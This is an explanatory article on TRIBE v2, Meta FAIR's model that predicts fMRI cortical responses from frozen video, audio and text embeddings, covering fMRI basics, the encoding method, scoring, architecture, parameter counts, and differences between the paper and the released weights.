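# TRIBE v2: predicting fMRI responses from pretrained video, audio and text embeddings

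## What is TRIBE v2, and what does it predict?

TRIBE v2 is an artificial neural network built by FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. It takes in video, audio or text and predicts the response that a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner would record in an average person's brain. The name is short for "TRImodal Brain Encoder", after the three kinds of input, or modalities. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) announced the model on 26 March 2026, together with its code and trained weights, which anyone may use non-commercially. The full paper, *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026), is dated 7 May 2026.

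TRIBE v2 predicts one number per second for each of 20,484 points on the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. It can also predict the signal at 8,802 locations in eight deeper regions. For a ten-minute film, the cortical output is a table of 600 rows and 20,484 columns. Each number is the predicted signal at one point, in standard deviations from that point's average over a scanning session, so 0.5 means moderately above the usual level there. Meta's announcement calls the model a "digital twin of human neural activity". This overstates what it does, because the model predicts fMRI recordings, which track neural activity slowly and indirectly.

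### What fMRI measures

An fMRI scanner detects brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of brain work harder, they use more oxygen, and nearby vessels widen and bring in fresh blood. Blood flow rises by 30 to 50%, while oxygen consumption rises by only 10 to 15% (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026, *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*). Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, distorts the scanner's magnetic field once it has given up its oxygen. The surplus of fresh blood flushes this haemoglobin away, and the image brightens at that spot, typically by 0.6 to 0.8% of the baseline. Researchers call this change the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

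The fMRI signal is also delayed, peaking four to six seconds after the neurons respond and taking 12 to 20 seconds to settle. A face that appears at second 10 of a film produces its strongest signal at about second 15, when responses to later moments have already begun to overlap with it. d'Ascoli and colleagues therefore shift the recordings by five seconds before training, so that the model pairs the scan at second 15 with the film at second 10. The shift does not remove the overlap. Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri dascoli 2026 tribe v2*, the documentation of a separate toolkit that includes the model, warns users against matching each predicted second to a single second of the stimulus.

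Even a perfect fMRI recording would show only part of what neurons are doing. Koc and colleagues report that the BOLD signal tracks local field potentials more closely than it tracks the spikes that neurons send to distant regions. Local field potentials are electrical signals that reflect the input to a patch of tissue and the processing within it. Real recordings are also noisy. Breathing changes the level of carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens vessels throughout the brain, and the heartbeat and small head movements add further fluctuations. The signal can disappear entirely near the sinuses and ear canals.

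### Voxels, vertices and parcels

A scanner divides the head into small cubes called voxels. At 3 tesla, a common field strength in research, a typical dataset contains about 100,000 voxels (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*).

Because the cortex is a thin folded sheet, researchers often transfer the voxel signals to a mesh of points, called vertices, that follows its surface. Meshes vary in density. *A non-monotonic code for event probability in the human brain* uses one with 163,842 vertices per hemisphere, while TRIBE v2 uses fsaverage5, a much coarser standard mesh with 20,484 vertices across both hemispheres. Each vertex takes its value from the part of the scan within 3 millimetres of a point halfway through the thickness of the cortex. The mesh is a template, so a given vertex lies in roughly the same anatomical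 place in everybody, which makes it possible to define an average person's response.

A parcel is a patch of cortex, larger than a vertex, whose signals researchers average into one value. Averaging cancels some noise but discards detail, so scores for parcels and vertices are not directly comparable. In *TRIBE*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) predicted 1,000 parcels with the earlier model, now known as TRIBE v1. Meta advertises TRIBE v2 as having 70 times the resolution of similar models.

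### How an encoding model works

TRIBE v2 is an encoding model. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) defines encoding models as algorithms that take stimuli as input and output the corresponding neural activations. Decoding models instead reconstruct stimuli, such as sentences or pictures, from brain scans.

Dupré la Tour and colleagues set out the usual procedure. A person lies in the scanner and watches films or listens to stories. The researchers describe the stimulus at each moment by a set of numbers, its features, such as how much motion each part of the screen contains or which objects are in view. They copy every feature at several delays, for example 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, so that the model can find the lag of the blood response for itself. Then, for each voxel separately, they look for the weights that best turn the features into the measured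 signal:

$$\hat{y}(t) = \sum_{j}\sum_{d} w_{j,d}\; x_j(t-d)$$

Here $x_j(t-d)$ is feature $j$'s value $d$ seconds before time $t$, $w_{j,d}$ is its weight, and $\hat{y}(t)$ is the predicted signal. The model is linear, meaning it only multiplies features by fixed weights and adds the results.

The number of weights soon gets out of hand. *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks*, a study that still follows this procedure in 2026, describes its films by 1,705 features for the content of scenes and 6,555 for motion, each at five delays. That makes 41,300 weights per voxel, whereas an hour of scanning at one image every two seconds yields 1,800 measurements. With so much freedom a model could fit the noise in its training data exactly and predict nothing else. Ridge regression guards against this by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

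$$\sum_t \big(y(t)-\hat{y}(t)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j,d} w_{j,d}^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the weights toward zero. The fitted model is then tested on how well it predicts responses to stimuli that were not used to fit it.

Features can also come from a neural network, without human labels. When the network processes a picture or a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers called an embedding. Inputs that the network processes in similar ways get similar embeddings, so an embedding carries information about the content. Over the past decade or so, feeding embeddings into a ridge regression has become a standard way to predict brain responses to images, speech and text. The wider idea dates back at least to 2008, when Tom Mitchell and colleagues predicted the brain activity associated with the meanings of nouns.

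TRIBE v2 takes its embeddings from three existing networks: V-JEPA 2 for video, Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 for audio and Llama 3.2 for text. All three are frozen, meaning that training does not change their weights. (heise online's *Meta FAIR* reported that Meta had trained them further, but the paper contradicts this.) The part that learns from brain recordings is built around a transformer, whereas the older models use a regression. A transformer is a network for sequences that, at each layer, recomputes every element as a mixture of all the elements, in proportions that depend on their content. For a film, the prediction for one moment can therefore draw on a line of dialogue from half a minute before.

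### Scoring a prediction

The standard score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the measured signal over time. Suppose that a model predicts five seconds of activity at one vertex and the scanner records the following:

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Measured | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The predicted values have a mean of 1, so their deviations from it are −1, 0, 2, 0 and −1. The measured values have a mean of 2 and deviations of −2, 1, 1, 1 and −1. Multiplying the deviations second by second and adding up gives 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5. The squared deviations sum to 6 for the prediction and 8 for the measurement, and the correlation is

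$$r = \frac{5}{\sqrt{6 \times 8}} \approx 0.72$$

The correlation $r$ is 1 when the two curves have exactly the same shape and 0 when they have no linear relation. Multiplying every predicted value by ten would leave $r$ at 0.72, because $r$ depends on whether the curves rise and fall together, not on how large the swings are. It is also sensitive to noise. Swapping the first two measured values lowers it to 0.29, even though the prediction is unchanged.

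d'Ascoli and colleagues compute this correlation for each person and each brain location, average the results, and call the average the encoding score. Scores in this field look low to a newcomer. TRIBE v1 won the 2025 round of Algonauts, a biennial competition in predicting brain responses, with an average of 0.21 on films unlike those in its training data. Squared, a correlation of 0.21 corresponds to less than 5% of the variance in the signal.

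Much of the remaining variance is beyond the reach of any model. If a person watches the same film twice, the two recordings differ, and a model that makes one prediction for the film cannot match both. The best score attainable in the face of such noise is the noise ceiling, for which Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, compare methods of estimation. For TRIBE v1, d'Ascoli and colleagues correlated each participant's responses to two viewings of the same films and derived the ceiling from that correlation, $\rho_{self}$:

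$$\rho_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + 1/\rho_{self}}}$$

If the two viewings correlate at 0.2, the ceiling is about 0.58, and a model that scores 0.29 reaches half of it. TRIBE v1 reached 0.54 of its ceiling on average. The 2025 paper mistakenly equates this with 54% of the explainable variance. Because 0.54 is a ratio of correlations, the share of variance is its square, about 29%.

Ceilings are estimates that depend on the method used. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* points out that hearing a story a second time does not engage the mind as the first hearing did, and it estimates its ceiling from how well a listener's responses agree with the average over all listeners. If the same is true of films, one person's responses to two viewings will agree less than they would without the effect of familiarity. A ceiling estimated from those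 responses will then be too low, and the model will look closer to the true ceiling than it is.

### Three limits of earlier models

In both TRIBE papers, d'Ascoli and colleagues say they departed from the usual procedure because it is linear, needs a separate model for each person, and handles only one modality.

A linear model cannot represent a brain area that responds to a voice only when the speaker's face is visible, unless one of the features already encodes that combination. The 2025 paper calls the assumption of a linear relation between network and brain "likely incorrect", and the 2026 paper treats it as known to be false. It is much less clear how much this assumption reduces prediction accuracy in practice. When d'Ascoli and colleagues removed the transformer from TRIBE v1, the encoding score fell from 0.31 to 0.23, but the transformer also combined information across time, so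 linearity may not account for the whole drop.

The competition offers a cleaner comparison. A team whose model was linear apart from the pretrained networks that supplied its features came fourth out of 263 with a score of 0.209, against 0.215 for the winner, TRIBE v1. Scotti and Tripathy (2025), who belonged to that team, concluded in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* that architecture hardly mattered and that the winners owed their places to how they averaged many models together. Gifford and colleagues report that the organisers' linear baseline scored only 0.09, so a linear model with good features could make up nearly all of the difference between the baseline and the winner. Xu (2026), in *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction*, found on three datasets that nonlinear models can do better than linear ones when they predict from the stimulus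 alone, as TRIBE v2 does. Linearity therefore seems to limit predictions, but less than the papers on TRIBE suggest.

Dupré la Tour and colleagues consider training a separate model for each person a strength, because it preserves the fine layout of each brain and makes every participant an independent replication of the result. But such a model can learn only from the hours that one person spent in the scanner, and it does not apply to anyone who was never scanned. Other researchers had begun to lift this restriction before TRIBE. *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* (Irani, 2024) describes an encoder, for images only, that trains on many people, datasets and scanners at once by learning a separate embedding for every voxel, and that adapts to a new person from few examples.

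Models of a single modality don't capture how the brain combines sight, sound and language, and d'Ascoli and colleagues cite evidence that the senses influence one another even in the primary sensory areas. Several earlier groups did predict brain responses from networks trained jointly on pictures and text, but they still used a linear mapping and mostly did not include sound or video.

The 2025 paper presents TRIBE v1 as the first encoding model to be nonlinear, multimodal and shared between people at once. If it was the first, it was only narrowly so, because the third-place team in the same competition had also combined visual, audio and text features in a recurrent network (an older kind of network for sequences), with a small output layer for each participant.

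## How are video, sound and words turned into one series of numbers?

A film's picture changes about 24 times a second, its sound wave has thousands of samples a second, and its words come at irregular intervals. The transformer in TRIBE v2 needs a single series with one entry per time step, so d'Ascoli and colleagues bring all three streams to a common rate of 2 Hz, or one entry every half-second. Each entry has 1,152 numbers, 384 each for the words, the sound and the picture.

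The frozen networks perform most of the conversion from video, sound and words to numbers. Only the last step of the conversion, which condenses each network's output to 384 numbers, is trained on brain recordings.

### What the three networks learned beforehand

Llama 3.2, a language model from Meta, learned from a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. TRIBE v2 uses the version with about three billion weights. V-JEPA 2 learned from internet-scale video without human labels, as Hugging Face's *V-JEPA 2* describes. It learned to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of a video from the visible parts.

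Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 was trained on recordings of speech. Meta's software documentation page *neuralset.extractors.audio.Wav2VecBert* describes two tasks that were combined in training. In one, the network had to distinguish the right representation of a hidden stretch of sound from several wrong ones. In the other, it had to fill in hidden stretches from the sound on either side. TRIBE v2 passes whole soundtracks through this speech model, and the embeddings may describe music and background noise less fully than speech.

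### Words

The text pathway starts from a transcript in which every word has a start time and a duration. For each word, d'Ascoli and colleagues put the 1,024 preceding words in front of it and run the whole passage through Llama. The embedding of "bank" then differs depending on whether the characters have been talking about rivers or loans. At 150 words a minute, 1,024 words go back almost seven minutes, further than any other part of TRIBE v2 reaches. (Brain Encoding Response Generator gives the limit as 1,024 tokens, which would be somewhat shorter.)

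Llama splits some words into several tokens, each with its own embedding, and a word's embedding is the average over its tokens. Each bin of the half-second grid then receives the sum of the embeddings of all words that overlap with it, so a word spoken from second 2.4 to second 2.7 counts in two bins. If nobody speaks during a bin, it holds zeros. Meta's *Source code for neuralset.extractors.base*, part of the library that extracts the embeddings, also uses zeros when a whole modality is absent, such as the video in an audio podcast.

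### Sound

According to Hugging Face's *Wav2Vec2-BERT*, Wav2Vec-BERT takes a mel spectrogram as input rather than the raw sound wave. A mel spectrogram is a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment, with the bands spaced roughly as human hearing distinguishes them. d'Ascoli and colleagues cut the soundtrack into 60-second chunks and run each through the network, which returns 50 embeddings for each second of sound.

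TRIBE v2 then resamples these embeddings to two a second, so that 25 become one. A single consonant often lasts less than a tenth of a second, and the resampled series no longer shows when in the half-second it occurred. This loss is probably harmless for predicting fMRI, because the blood response is far too slow to follow individual speech sounds.

### Video

For every half-second bin, V-JEPA 2 receives 64 frames from the preceding four seconds. These windows overlap, so the network processes each moment of the film eight times.

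V-JEPA 2 divides these frames into patches, each 16 pixels square and two frames deep. It works at 256 by 256 pixels, so a window of 64 frames makes 8,192 patches, and every layer produces an embedding for each patch. d'Ascoli and colleagues average each layer's embeddings into one because the full set would be unmanageably large. With 1,408 numbers per patch, 20 stored layers and four bytes per number, each half-second of video would take up about 0.9 gigabytes, and the roughly 100 hours of training video about 670 terabytes. Averaging reduces the total to about 80 gigabytes.

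Averaging removes most of the information about where things are in the picture, so a face at the left edge of the screen gives nearly the same result as the same face at the right edge. d'Ascoli and colleagues expect this to worsen predictions for the early visual areas of the brain, where neighbouring points in the field of view activate neighbouring points on the cortex. Averaging also loses detail about timing, because the patches span the full four seconds. The order of events is preserved only to the extent that the individual embeddings already encode motion.

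### From many layers to 1,152 numbers

Each of the three networks has dozens of layers, and each layer produces its own embedding of the input. Early layers tend to represent simple properties, such as edges or pitch, and late layers more abstract ones, such as objects or meaning. The brain has a comparable progression from the primary sensory areas to regions that respond to categories and language. An embedding from a single depth might predict responses well in some regions and poorly in others, so d'Ascoli and colleagues use embeddings from several depths, with the aim of "retaining both low-level and high-level information".

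TRIBE v2 splits the layers of each network into groups and averages the embeddings within each group. The paper does not give the number of groups, but a configuration file that Meta published with the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, sets cut points at 50%, 75% and 100% of each network's depth. This produces two groups, the third quarter of the layers and the last quarter.

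The first half of every network therefore goes unused, which fits poorly with the aim of keeping low-level information. In the library code, the extraction step stores 20 evenly spaced layers. Using the release's cut points, the code then averages stored layers 10 to 14 into the first group and 15 to 20 into the second. The earliest of V-JEPA 2's 40 layers to be used is about the nineteenth. The choice looks deliberate, since Meta filed the training run under the name "half_depth". Middle layers may still carry a good deal of low-level information, but the unused early layers are where one would look for it first.

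The two group averages for each modality, $h_m^{(1)}$ and $h_m^{(2)}$, are then joined end to end, and a linear layer reduces them to 384 numbers:

$$z_m = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(W_m\,[\,h_m^{(1)};\,h_m^{(2)}\,] + b_m\big)$$

$$x = [\,z_{\text{text}};\;z_{\text{audio}};\;z_{\text{video}}\,]$$

Here $m$ is the modality, and the semicolons join the lists end to end. Training on brain recordings sets the matrix $W_m$ and the offset $b_m$, so this layer can extract combinations of features that help predict the fMRI signal. The final list $x$ has 3 × 384 = 1,152 entries.

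Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the 384 numbers from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation. Learned factors may then rescale each number. Before any such rescaling, the lists 2, 4, 6 and 20, 40, 60 would both become −1.22, 0, 1.22. Without normalisation, a network whose embeddings contained large numbers could outweigh the other two.

### Embedding sizes in the paper and in the released model

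The paper gives each text embedding 2,048 numbers, each audio embedding 1,024 and each video embedding 1,280. The figures for text and video do not match the released model. Meta's configuration file lists no sizes, but it names the text network as Llama-3.2-3B and the video network as the "giant" version of V-JEPA 2, which takes 64 frames at 256 pixels.

An independent developer has converted the released weights for use in the programming language Rust and published them on Hugging Face. A file derived from Meta's original lists two groups of 3,072 numbers for text, two of 1,024 for audio and two of 1,408 for video. Hugging Face's *V-JEPA2 ViT-g → MLX (TRIBE vision backbone)*, a separate conversion of the video network, also gives 1,408. The paper's two figures are therefore almost certainly wrong, at least for the model that Meta released.

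The paper's mistake about embedding sizes does not affect the rest of the architecture, because each modality is converted to 384 numbers regardless. But embeddings of the sizes given in the paper would not fit the released weights.

### A ten-second clip, step by step

Suppose TRIBE v2 receives a ten-second clip of a woman speaking 25 words. The code separates the soundtrack from the picture, and a speech-recognition program, WhisperX, transcribes the words and records when each one starts and ends. At 2 Hz, ten seconds make 20 time bins. The table shows the data after each step, using the released model's sizes.

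| Step | Text | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 25 timed words | 10 s of sound | 20 windows of 64 frames |
| Output of one layer | 25 × 3,072 | 500 × 1,024 | 20 × 8,192 × 1,408 |
| One layer, on the 2 Hz grid | 20 × 3,072 | 20 × 1,024 | 20 × 1,408 |
| All 20 stored layers | 20 × 20 × 3,072 | 20 × 20 × 1,024 | 20 × 20 × 1,408 |
| Two group averages | 20 × 2 × 3,072 | 20 × 2 × 1,024 | 20 × 2 × 1,408 |
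| Groups joined | 20 × 6,144 | 20 × 2,048 | 20 × 2,816 |
| Linear layer and normalisation | 20 × 384 | 20 × 384 | 20 × 384 |

Joining the entries in the last row gives a 20 × 1,152 table, or 23,040 numbers for the whole ten-second clip. A single layer of V-JEPA 2 produces about 231 million numbers for the same clip before the patches are averaged.

The first seven bins end less than four seconds into the clip, so Meta's *Source code for neuralset.extractors.video* fills the rest of each four-second window by repeating the opening frame. For the first bin, which ends at 0.5 seconds, 56 of the 64 frames are the opening frame and 8 come from later in the clip. From the eighth bin, which ends at 4 seconds, the windows contain no repeats.

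The words are short of context too, since the first has no words before it and the last has only 24. If the same ten seconds came from the middle of a feature film, Llama would receive up to 1,024 words of earlier dialogue and V-JEPA 2 would receive real frames throughout. The embeddings would differ, and the predicted brain response might too. Researchers who cut a film into short clips therefore give the model slightly different input from those who run it whole.

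### Audio embeddings contain information about later sound

Llama processes text from left to right, so a word's embedding depends only on that word and the ones before it. The video windows also end with the current bin. But Wav2Vec-BERT learned to fill in gaps using the audio on both sides, and each of its embeddings can draw on the entire chunk. For example, a gunshot at second 40 can change the audio embedding for second 20. An embedding at the start of a chunk can draw on nearly a minute of later audio, while one at the end can draw on almost none.

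A listener in the scanner does not know what sounds are coming, but part of the look-ahead is legitimate. The matching scan comes five seconds later, when the person has heard more of the soundtrack and the signal may already show the brain's response to some of it. But information from further ahead could let the model predict a change in activity before the sound that causes it, which would be misleading in a study of surprise or expectation.

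Even without the audio, the predictions would still depend partly on later input, because the configuration file allows the transformer to use later time steps from every modality. The text embeddings are also slightly early, since a word's full embedding enters the series in the bin where the word begins, before the speaker has finished saying it.

### Text files and still images

TRIBE v2 also accepts a text file. According to GitHub's *TRIBE v2*, the instructions that accompany the code, the program converts the text to speech and then transcribes the speech to find out when each word occurs. Wav2Vec-BERT processes the synthetic voice and Llama processes the words, while the video part of the series stays at zero. The model therefore predicts how the brain responds to hearing the text. To predict the response to reading it, a user would have to supply a video that shows the words on a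 screen.

The choice of voice can affect the prediction because it determines the sound and pace of the words. Brain Encoding Response Generator reports that gTTS, a tool that uses Google's speech synthesiser, reads the text aloud. For their own language experiments, d'Ascoli and colleagues used a different program, Pocket TTS. They took those experiments from a French dataset and translated the sentences into English before synthesising them. The released configuration also sets the transcription language to English.

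Still images must be converted to video. For their visual experiments, d'Ascoli and colleagues turned each picture into a static video and showed it for one second every eight seconds. The instructions on GitHub mention video, audio and text files but not images, so users may need to make the static video themselves. The Rust version has a function for this, and an example in AlphaNeural's *TRIBE v2*, a copy of its documentation, holds one picture for five seconds. V-JEPA 2 then receives 64 identical frames. If the video has no soundtrack, the text and audio parts of the series are zero.

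### What the extraction costs

d'Ascoli and colleagues extracted the embeddings in 24 hours using 128 older Nvidia graphics processors (V100s with 32 gigabytes of memory each). Training TRIBE v2 itself also took 24 hours, but on only one such processor.

The three networks are frozen, so their embeddings for a given film never change. The researchers could therefore compute the embeddings once, save them to disk and reuse them in every training run. They saved the embeddings from 20 layers of each network, rather than just the group averages, so they could also try other ways of grouping the layers without repeating the extraction. A user who wants a prediction for a new film still has to run all three networks on it. Brain Encoding Response Generator recommends a graphics processor with at least 16 gigabytes of memory for this and warns that an ordinary processor is very slow.

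## How does the model turn that series into a predicted brain response?

Once the embeddings are on disk, TRIBE v2 processes them in windows of 100 seconds. At two entries a second, a window is a table of 200 rows and 1,152 columns. The network turns it into a table of 100 rows and 20,484 columns, with one row per second of fMRI and one column per cortical vertex. d'Ascoli and colleagues describe these steps:

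| Step | What it does | Size afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Supplies the embeddings of words, sound and picture | 200 × 1,152 |
| Position embeddings | Mark each row with its place in the window | 200 × 1,152 |
| Transformer | Mixes information between rows, in eight layers | 200 × 1,152 |
| Pooling | Averages each pair of half-second rows | 100 × 1,152 |
| Subject block | Computes the signal at every vertex for one person | 100 × 20,484 |

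For the deeper regions of the brain, the last step produces 8,802 columns, one per voxel. Predicting these regions requires a separate training run, which has its own command in the GitHub repository. The released weights cover only the cortex.

### Marking the order of the rows

Without position information, a transformer cannot use the order of its inputs. Shuffling the 200 rows would only shuffle the outputs in the same way, and the model could not learn that the blood response is delayed. d'Ascoli and colleagues therefore add to each row a list of 1,152 learned numbers that depends only on the row's position in the window. The released model also uses rotary position embeddings, which make the influence of one row on another depend on the distance between them.

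According to the paper, the researchers also add a subject embedding at this point, a learned list of numbers that identifies the person in the scanner, but Meta's configuration file switches it off. The transformer in the released model therefore computes the same thing for everyone, and individual differences enter only at the last step. This helps when predicting the response of a new person, who has no subject embedding.

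### Attention across time

Each of the transformer's eight layers has two parts. The first, attention, computes three lists from every row: a query, a key and a value. It does this in eight parallel heads, and in each head the lists have 1,152 / 8 = 144 numbers. The weight that row $i$ gives to row $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{144}\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{200} \exp\big(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{144}\big)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{200} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

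The output $o_i$ is a weighted average of all 200 values. If only two rows matter and their scores (the terms inside the exponential) are 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. In another scene the scores might be 0 and 2, and the weights would swap. Each head computes its own 200 × 200 weights, so different heads can link moments by different criteria.

The second part of a layer processes each row separately. It expands the 1,152 numbers to 4,608, applies a nonlinear function, and reduces them back to 1,152. The nonlinear function lets the network represent combinations of features that a linear model cannot form by itself.

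A conventional encoding model gives each delayed feature a fixed weight, so the weight for a four-second delay is the same in every scene. Suppose a character in a thriller hides a knife under a pillow at second 20, and the camera returns to the pillow at second 80. To connect the two moments, this model would need a weight for a 60-second delay, which it would then apply throughout the film. Attention can give second 20 a large weight at second 80 because of what the two moments contain, and ignore the 60-second delay elsewhere in the film. d'Ascoli and colleagues don't publish an analysis of the attention weights, so it is unclear how often the trained model makes such distant connections.

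The paper compares TRIBE v2 with a version that replaces the transformer with a linear filter spanning nine seconds. TRIBE v2 predicts better, but as in the similar test of TRIBE v1, the replacement removes both the transformer's nonlinearity and its access to more distant time points, so that access may not explain the difference. The linear version also still receives some distant context through Llama's embeddings, so the transformer's longer time span probably matters more for video and audio than for text.

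One advantage of separate filters for each location over attention is that each vertex can have its own delays. In TRIBE v2, all vertices share the same attention weights. If one region responds after four seconds and another after six, the transformer has to produce both an earlier and a later version of the signal among its 1,152 columns. The subject block can then use the version that matches each region's delay.

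fMRI signals drift slowly over a session for reasons unrelated to the film, and d'Ascoli and colleagues found that the long windows also let the model use this drift to score well in regions that are otherwise hard to predict. The drift was most noticeable in the silent-video and podcast datasets. The researchers removed the slow trend from all recordings, which lowered the scores considerably but made them a better measure of how well the model predicts responses to the stimulus.

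### The five-second offset

d'Ascoli and colleagues apply the five-second shift for the blood response to whole windows:

$$\hat{Y}_{[0,\;T]} = f\big(X_{[-5,\;T-5]}\big)$$

Here $X$ is the series of embeddings, $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted fMRI signal and $T$ is the window's length, 100 seconds. The transformer could probably learn the delay without an offset between the film and fMRI windows, but the first few seconds of fMRI would then mostly reflect film outside the window, and the last few seconds of film would have almost no matching response.

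*Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026), which uses the model to generate artificial scans, explains that the first row of the output is a prediction for the scan five seconds after the film begins. The GitHub instructions describe the same shift in the opposite direction, with predictions "offset by 5 seconds in the past". Under both descriptions, row 10 lines up with second 10 of the film and second 15 of the scan. A researcher who compares the predictions with a real recording has to shift one of them by five seconds, and only once.

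The five-second offset is a compromise, since the response can peak a second earlier or later. In a region that peaks after four seconds, the scan at second 15 mainly reflects second 11 of the film, but the offset pairs it with the row for second 10. The transformer can correct for this only because it can attend to later rows as well as earlier ones. Some access to later input is therefore useful here, although it makes studies of expectation awkward.

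No offset helps at the edges of a window. The training windows follow one another without overlapping, and the transformer receives no rows from before the current window. The first rows of fMRI still contain the end of responses to earlier scenes, so the first seconds of each window are likely to be harder to predict than the middle.

### The subject block

After pooling, 1,152 numbers describe each second of the window. The subject block turns them into a predicted signal for a particular person:

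$$\hat{y}_{s,v}(t) = b_{s,v} + \sum_{k=1}^{1152} W_{s,k,v}\; z_k(t)$$

In this formula, $z_k(t)$ is the $k$-th of the 1,152 numbers at second $t$, $s$ is the participant and $v$ is the brain location. The weights $W$ form a three-dimensional table, or tensor, of shape (participants, 1,152, locations). To predict participant 7's response, the model uses the seventh slice, a matrix of 1,152 × 20,484 weights. d'Ascoli and colleagues adapted the idea from earlier work on decoding speech from brain recordings.

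Each of the 1,152 numbers traces a curve over the window, and all participants share these curves. The subject block sets how much each curve contributes to the prediction at each vertex in each person. If two people's face-selective areas lie at slightly different places on the standard mesh, the block can give the same curves large weights at different vertices. It cannot change the curves, so if one viewer follows the dialogue and another studies the scenery, the model can represent the difference only by mixing the same curves in different proportions, which stay fixed for the whole film.

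The released model has another layer before the subject block, according to *tribev2 0.0.2*, the source code of the Rust version. This layer is the same for everyone and expands the 1,152 numbers to 2,048, even though it is called a "low-rank head". There is no nonlinear function between the two layers, so multiplying their matrices together would give a single 1,152 × 20,484 matrix per person with exactly the same predictions. The extra width may make training easier, but it does not allow the model to represent anything new.

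The code also applies the subject block before averaging the pairs of rows, while the paper describes the reverse order. Both operations are linear, so the result is the same.

### Where the parameters are

Each participant's slice of the subject block has 1,152 × 20,484 weights, or about 23.6 million. TRIBE v2 has one slice for each of the 25 people it trains on and one more for people outside the training data. The 26 slices together have about 614 million weights.

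The transformer is much smaller. In each of its eight layers, attention uses four matrices of 1,152 × 1,152, and the second part uses two of 1,152 × 4,608. Each layer therefore has 12 × 1,152², or about 15.9 million, weights, and the eight layers have about 127 million in total.

d'Ascoli and colleagues do not give a total for TRIBE v2. The table estimates it in millions of weights, from the layer sizes in the paper and the configuration file. The three frozen networks are not included.

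| Part | Paper's description | Model as trained | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layers and position embeddings | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Transformer | 127.4 | 127.4 | 127.4 |
| Shared layer of 2,048 | – | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Subject block | 614.1 | 1,091.3 | 42.0 |
| Total | 746.9 | 1,226.5 | 177.2 |
| Subject block's share | 82% | 89% | 24% |

The subject block therefore holds most of the weights during training. Adding another 25 people to the training data would almost double the size of the model without enlarging the transformer.

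The released weights contain only the slice for unseen people. In the Rust version, they fill a 709-megabyte file. At four bytes per weight, that is 177 million weights, which agrees with the estimate. Nearly three quarters of them are in the transformer.

Some sources nevertheless say the model has one billion parameters. NeuralPrint's *A Predictive Foundation Model for Human Brain Activity*, the documentation of a website built on TRIBE v2, gives this as the number of trainable parameters, which is roughly right for the model as trained. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) also calls TRIBE a one-billion-parameter model, but it uses the released weights, which have less than a fifth as many parameters.

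The number may come from TRIBE v1, which Meta called a "1B parameter model" in a 2025 post quoted by the news site LatestLY. Most of that model's weights were in its transformer, which was 3,072 numbers wide and so had about 906 million weights by the same calculation. Its subject block, which covered four people and 1,000 parcels, needed only 12 million. The two models are of similar size in training, but TRIBE v2's transformer is about a seventh as large.

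### Modality dropout

During training, d'Ascoli and colleagues randomly replace whole modalities with zeros. Each of the three has a 30% chance of removal, and if all three would disappear, the program draws again. The share of windows that keep all three is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{1 - 0.3^3} = \frac{0.343}{0.973} \approx 0.35$$

About 45% of windows keep two modalities and 19% keep only one, assuming that every window starts with all three. Only one of the four training datasets, made up of a television series and films, has video, sound and words together, so in practice fewer than 35% of windows are complete.

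Words and speech sounds nearly always occur together in ordinary films, so a network trained only on complete windows could learn to depend on one of them and fail when it was missing. Modality dropout replaces some inputs with zeros during training, so the network learns to predict from the rest. The missing inputs of a silent film or a podcast are replaced with zeros in the same way.

*RABBiT* (2026), which presents a rival model for speech, had to rely on this when it ran TRIBE v2 on spoken stories with the video set to zero. It acknowledges that TRIBE v2 was trained with video sometimes missing, but cautions that the model "still optimizes for the joint case". The caution is only partly justified, because windows with all three modalities are a minority in training, and about 86 of the 452 hours of training scans come from people listening to podcasts. But TRIBE v2 has to use one transformer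 for every combination of inputs, unlike a model devoted to speech.

### Subject dropout and the average response

The subject block has a slice for each of 25 people, so it has none for a 26th. d'Ascoli and colleagues solve this with a second kind of dropout. During training, the program has a 10% chance of using an "unseen subject" layer instead of the participant's own slice. This layer has to predict the recording without information about whose it is. In the code quoted by *tribev2 0.0.2*, the layer is one more slice of the same tensor.

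The layer learns an average because training penalises squared errors. Suppose two people watch the same scene and their signals at one vertex are 1.0 and 0.2. A single prediction $p$ for both has a total error of $(1.0 - p)^2 + (0.2 - p)^2$, which is smallest at the mean, $p = 0.6$. Across all participants and scenes, training pushes the layer toward the response that people have in common. The layer trains on only a tenth of the windows, but these come from all participants and total about 40 hours of recordings in each pass through the data.

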